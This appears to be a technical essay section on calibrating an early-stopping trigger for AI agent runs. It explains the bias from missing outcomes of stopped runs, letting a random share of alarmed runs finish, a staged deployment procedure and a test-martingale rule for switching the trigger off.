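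Recalibrating an agent trigger can be harmful because the outcomes of stopped runs are missing. Suppose a threshold stops 5% of good runs, and the operator later sets a new one using only recent runs that finished successfully. Those data exclude the good runs with the highest failure scores, because the trigger stopped them. A threshold that stops 5% of the remaining good runs therefore stops 9.75% of all good runs. After four such recalibrations, the trigger stops 22.6% of all good runs, even if neither the agent nor the tasks have changed. Each recalibration still appears to meet the 5% target.

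### Letting some alarmed runs continue

The remedy is to ignore a random share of alarms and let those runs finish. The payment company Stripe faced the same problem with transactions it blocked as fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explains how adding randomness to the live system let the company evaluate its current model and collect unbiased training data for the next one.

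In the running example, the trigger raises an alarm on 190 of 1,000 runs. Suppose the company lets a random 10% of those runs continue, and three of the 19 succeed. The estimated share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{3}{19} \approx 16\%,$$

with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 3.4% to 39.6%. The trigger might be excellent or quite bad. With 16 successes among 100 continued runs, the interval would narrow to between about 9% and 25%, but at a 10% continuation rate that takes 1,000 alarms, or more than 5,000 tasks.

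The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that raised an alarm, so it differs from the 16%. To estimate it, the company also needs the number of successful runs that never raised an alarm, which here is 570. Each continued run represents ten alarms, so the three that succeeded represent about 30 false alarms. The estimated false-alarm rate is therefore 30 out of 600, or 5%. Using the ends of the earlier interval gives a range from 1.1% to 11.7%.

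Getting this information by finishing the 19 runs costs $9.50, a tenth of what the trigger would otherwise save, and the three solutions are worth $30.

The runs allowed to continue after an alarm must be chosen at random. If an engineer picks the alarms that look doubtful, the sample will contain too many false alarms. The system should also ignore all later alarms on a continued run, and nobody should give the agent extra help because of the alarm. Separate checks on dangerous actions should stay on.

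Some runs that the trigger flags should still be allowed to continue at random, even after the trigger seems reliable. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* studies a simple version of the problem in which all cases look alike, and finds that the policy with the best long-run average reward always keeps some chance of accepting a case. Another reason to keep sampling is that the agent and its tasks can change at any time.

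### A procedure for deployment

None of these studies tests a complete deployment procedure, but their results suggest a sensible order of steps.

1. Run the trigger silently. It scores live runs and records when it would have stopped them, but every run finishes. The operator can then measure false alarms, missed failures, savings and the delay from each check. Thirty successful runs are enough to catch a large problem. If the trigger would have stopped four or more of them, the operator should recalibrate it. This test would detect a false-alarm rate of 27.8% about 98% of the time, and would wrongly reject a trigger with a rate of 5% about 6% of the time. Proving that the rate is below 5% takes more runs.

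2. Turn the trigger on for a random half of the tasks. This shows what silent operation can't, such as whether restarts work, whether stopped runs leave a mess, and how people respond to handoffs. It is a poor way to measure small losses. Detecting a drop from 60% to 57% in tasks solved, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 4,200 tasks in each half.

3. Turn the trigger on for all tasks, but let a random share of alarmed runs continue. The operator might start with half of them and reduce the share to 10% once the results look stable. Each result must then be weighted by the share that applied at the time.

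4. Return to silent operation whenever the agent's model, scaffold or tools change, or a new kind of task arrives. Since every run finishes, the operator can recalibrate the threshold without missing outcomes. The operator should also recheck the AUC, because a new threshold won't help if the predictor can no longer rank the runs.

5. Decide in advance when to switch the trigger off. A sudden jump in the share of runs stopped should return it to silent operation at once. The operator also needs a rule based on the outcomes of continued runs.

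Checking those outcomes every week creates the same problem as checking a run many times, since even a good trigger will eventually look bad by chance. A test martingale avoids this. Suppose the operator can accept up to 20% of alarms being false and wants to detect a rise to 40%. The evidence against the trigger starts at 1. Each continued run that succeeds multiplies it by $0.4/0.2 = 2$, and each one that fails multiplies it by $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. The operator switches the trigger off when the evidence reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever switching off an acceptable trigger is at most 5%, however long the operator keeps checking.

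Three successes among 19 continued runs bring the evidence down to 0.08, so the trigger stays on. Five successes in a row would switch it off. On SWE-bench Pro, where 57% of StopLoss's alarms on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs were false, the rule would need about a dozen continued runs on average to switch the trigger off. That means roughly 120 alarms if 10% of alarmed runs continue, but only 24 if half do, so the continuation rate should be high at first. After the trigger is switched off, the step budget still limits each run, and the predictor can keep scoring runs without raising alarms while the operator looks for the cause.
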